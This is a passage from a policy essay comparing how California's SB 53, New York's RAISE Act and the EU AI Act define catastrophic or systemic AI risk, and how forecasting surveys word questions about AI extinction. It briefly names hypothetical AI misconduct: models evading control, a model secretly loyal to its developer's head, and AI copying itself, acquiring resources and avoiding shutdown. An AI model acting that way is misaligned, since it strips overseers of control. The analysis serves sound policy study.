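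New York has copied much of this law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the state's own bill or replace its entire text with California's, then agreed to a compromise. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

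The Assembly's version of the amendment, published by the New York State Senate, has the same thresholds and single-incident rule. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and explicitly excludes falls in share value from loss of property. A repeat of the 2010 Flash Crash would therefore not meet the $1 billion threshold through falling share prices alone.

The wording on loss of control may also differ. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at the firm Wiley, quotes the signed law as covering a model that evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If that phrase is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, the definition is circular, and a court or regulator would have to work out what the phrase adds.

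### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act uses the broader term "systemic risk" for risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models that have a significant impact on the EU market (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024). The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale as other businesses build on the model.

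This definition has no minimum death toll and no single-incident rule. According to *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025), the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. That threshold measures the computing used to train a model, and a model could pass it without harming anyone.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must look for a range of risks and always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code's examples of other risks include major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

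| Law | Numerical threshold for harm | Single incident required? | Mass unemployment | Erosion of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | None | No, but refers to "events or incidents" | Unclear | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | Yes | Not covered in itself | Not covered in itself |
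| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Yes | Not covered in itself | Not covered in itself |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | None | No | Possibly, as harm to society | Yes, as a risk to consider |

The EU definition, however, covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If thousands of companies replaced workers with cheap and fairly ordinary AI systems, the resulting unemployment might be severe without legally being a systemic risk. The Act also excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as the robot armies in Forethought's coup scenarios.

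### The case for narrow definitions

AI's role in a single incident is much easier to prove than its role in a social trend such as mass unemployment. After an attack, investigators can count the injured and check the model's logs to see whether it gave the attacker useful help. Suppose instead that unemployment in a state rises by three percentage points while employers adopt models from six developers, interest rates go up and two large factories move abroad. Economists would first have to estimate how many jobs would have disappeared without AI, then divide responsibility among the six developers and the employers who dismissed people. Such questions can take longer to settle than a court can wait. Economic historians still disagree about why British wages stagnated two centuries ago.

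Companies also need to know what the law requires of them. A developer can test whether a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, but no test could show whether it will weaken democracy over the next twenty years. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the legal definition of that risk included damage to democracy, a company that called its product good for public debate might have to defend the claim in court.

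Each year, California's Department of Technology must consider whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must take into account whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check this. These criteria favour simple tests, which is sensible for a law that imposes penalties. They would be difficult to meet with a definition based on harm to society as a whole.

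Lawmakers who define catastrophic risk narrowly may still consider other harms important. Parliament dealt with child labour through factory laws and with urban disease through public health laws, and one law covering every harm of industrialisation would probably have worked less well than either. Unemployment insurance and election law may similarly deal with some effects of AI better than a law on catastrophic risk would.

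### Harms without an incident

However, the other laws this defence relies on may not exist, or may depend on institutions that AI has already weakened. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence through many decisions to delegate to AI, none of which needs to injure anyone or break a law. California's definition would not apply to any of these decisions. It might cover the final cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, but it would not cover the years of damage that made society fragile.

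The single-incident rule can give strange results even for physical injuries. If AI systems caused 10,000 separate accidents with 40 serious injuries in each, 400,000 people would be seriously hurt, but no accident would pass the casualty threshold. One accident that seriously injured 51 people would pass it if the model had done one of the three listed things. California's rule also doesn't depend on whether the harm is permanent. The 51 people might all recover, while citizens who permanently lost the power to remove their government might never appear in the casualty figures.

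Some routes to a dictatorship would be hard to fit into the definition. A model secretly loyal to the head of the company that made it would be obeying someone at its developer, though it might be evading the control of a user such as an army. An elected president who used AI to weaken limits on the office could rely on the exclusion for lawful federal activity if each step was lawful.

Broad wording is also a problem because it gives companies a lot of freedom to decide what matters. According to CSET, developers following the EU code estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, then add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. A company could study harm to democratic processes in depth or cover it briefly, and a regulator would struggle to say how much work was enough. Developers must always assess four risks, which sets a firmer minimum, but three of the four are similar to risks on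 California's list.

Lawmakers can consider permanence without assigning it a number. When the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems, it must weigh how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome, as well as imbalances of power and the likely benefits. These criteria apply to particular uses of AI, such as helping choose whom to hire, but a similar test could apply to wider changes.

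Laws could reasonably use narrow definitions for penalties and broad ones for monitoring and reporting duties. For example, a government could track AI's share of business decisions without having to prove that any company was at fault. By that standard, the US federal Act is narrower than it needs to be. It imposes no penalties, so Congress could have included permanent tyranny or a gradual loss of human influence with little downside.

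### What the surveys ask

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. It defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The five-year limit excludes many slow disasters. Koch and colleagues estimate that the depopulation of the Americas removed a tenth of humanity, but it would not count because it took about a century.

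The tournament included "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median forecast was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For the wider category of catastrophes caused by AI, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The experts' forecast was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and about six times for catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points was larger for catastrophe, at about ten compared with under three.

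In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts instead asked how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. A separate group answered a version that specified the cause as humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. But the second probability should be no higher than the first, because any disaster that fits the second question also fits the first. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine, or the two groups may have understood the questions differently.

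The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" is also open to interpretation. One researcher might include a future in which people are rich but have no say in how the world is run, while another might think of slavery. If both answer 5%, they may be predicting very different things.

Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so their results are better evidence of how wording affects answers than of what researchers believe today.

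### Sceptics and worried experts

After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why the groups disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read and debated, and revised their forecasts.

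Their main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. A well-fed population under a permanent dictatorship would not qualify, nor would a rich society that had lost all influence to AI. The definition is therefore narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's definitions and AI Impacts' wording.

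The debate changed few minds. The median sceptic began with a forecast of 0.10% and ended with 0.12%, while the median worried expert moved from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried experts who lowered their forecasts, three gave the public and political attention to AI after the release of GPT-4 as the reason, so even that movement owed little to the sceptics' arguments. When Rosenberg and colleagues changed the question, however, the answers looked very different:

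| Question | Worried experts | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 to 1 |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Any of the same set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 to 1 |

Besides extinction, the wider set of outcomes included a human population reduced by at least half and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Adding these outcomes greatly reduced the ratio but increased the gap in percentage points. Only the longer time horizon reduced both. The ratio is more useful for judging whether people agree about the rough size of a risk, and the gap in percentage points is more useful for judging how much they disagree about the expected number of victims.

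The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would greatly reduce well-being by 2100, twice the worried experts' figure. But the largest disagreement was about AI deliberately causing extinction. The worried experts gave this a 12% chance, and the sceptics gave it 0.02%. Many sceptics thought it would be very difficult to kill every human being, however capable the AI.

Although the two groups agree about the risk over 1,000 years, they disagree about its timing. The worried experts expected most of the danger before 2100. The sceptics' median forecasts were a 12% chance of a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. (The medians for separate periods don't add up exactly to the median for the total, because different people can be in the middle each time.) Someone who expects the danger this century has much more reason to act now than someone who expects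 it in 2700. Part of the agreement may also reflect shared ignorance, since hardly anyone has good grounds for a forecast about the next millennium.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) summarises the result by reporting that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That is fair if "catastrophe" includes centuries of misery, but a reader who took the word to mean extinction would misunderstand what the sceptics believed.

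Both groups expected a very large change. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried experts. They disagreed about when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried experts' median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Some participants added that this would not necessarily be bad.

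Participants disagreed, both within and between groups, about whether extremely fast economic growth by 2070 would be a good or bad sign. Some thought such growth would suggest that people could control powerful AI, since they had made it so useful. Others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. This disagreement is direct evidence against reading a forecast of large social change as a forecast of catastrophe.

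Events before 2030 seemed unlikely to settle the disagreement. One of the best test questions the participants found was whether evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between forecasts. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

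The study had 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, is a journal version of the study, but its forecasts date from 2023. The gap between the two sides' forecasts may also matter less for policy than its size suggests. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

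### From one category to another

Extinction would also be a catastrophe under the tournament's definition, so someone who gives extinction a 3% chance must give catastrophe at least 3%, but could consistently give it 4% or 60%. Someone who gives catastrophe a 12% chance could consistently give extinction any chance from zero to 12%.

People who agree about the risks can also give different numbers because they were asked different questions. Suppose two researchers each see a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a separate 10% chance that humanity will survive but permanently lose control. The first would answer 15% to AI Impacts' question, which covers both outcomes, while the second would answer 5% if asked about extinction or collapse, as in the sceptics study. A newspaper could then wrongly report that one is three times as worried as the other.

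A single number can also hide uncertainty. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET describes methods that report both figures, which it calls "belief" and "plausibility". For AI, a forecaster might have firm reasons to put the risk at 1% or more and still be unable to rule out 20%.

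The legal categories are even harder to connect, because neither California's catastrophic risk nor a gradual loss of human control is a subset of the other. Suppose good enforcement reduced the chance of an incident that met California's definition from 20% to 2%. AI would be safer in an important way, but people might then trust it with more of their decisions, and the chance that they would gradually lose control of their institutions could stay the same or even rise.
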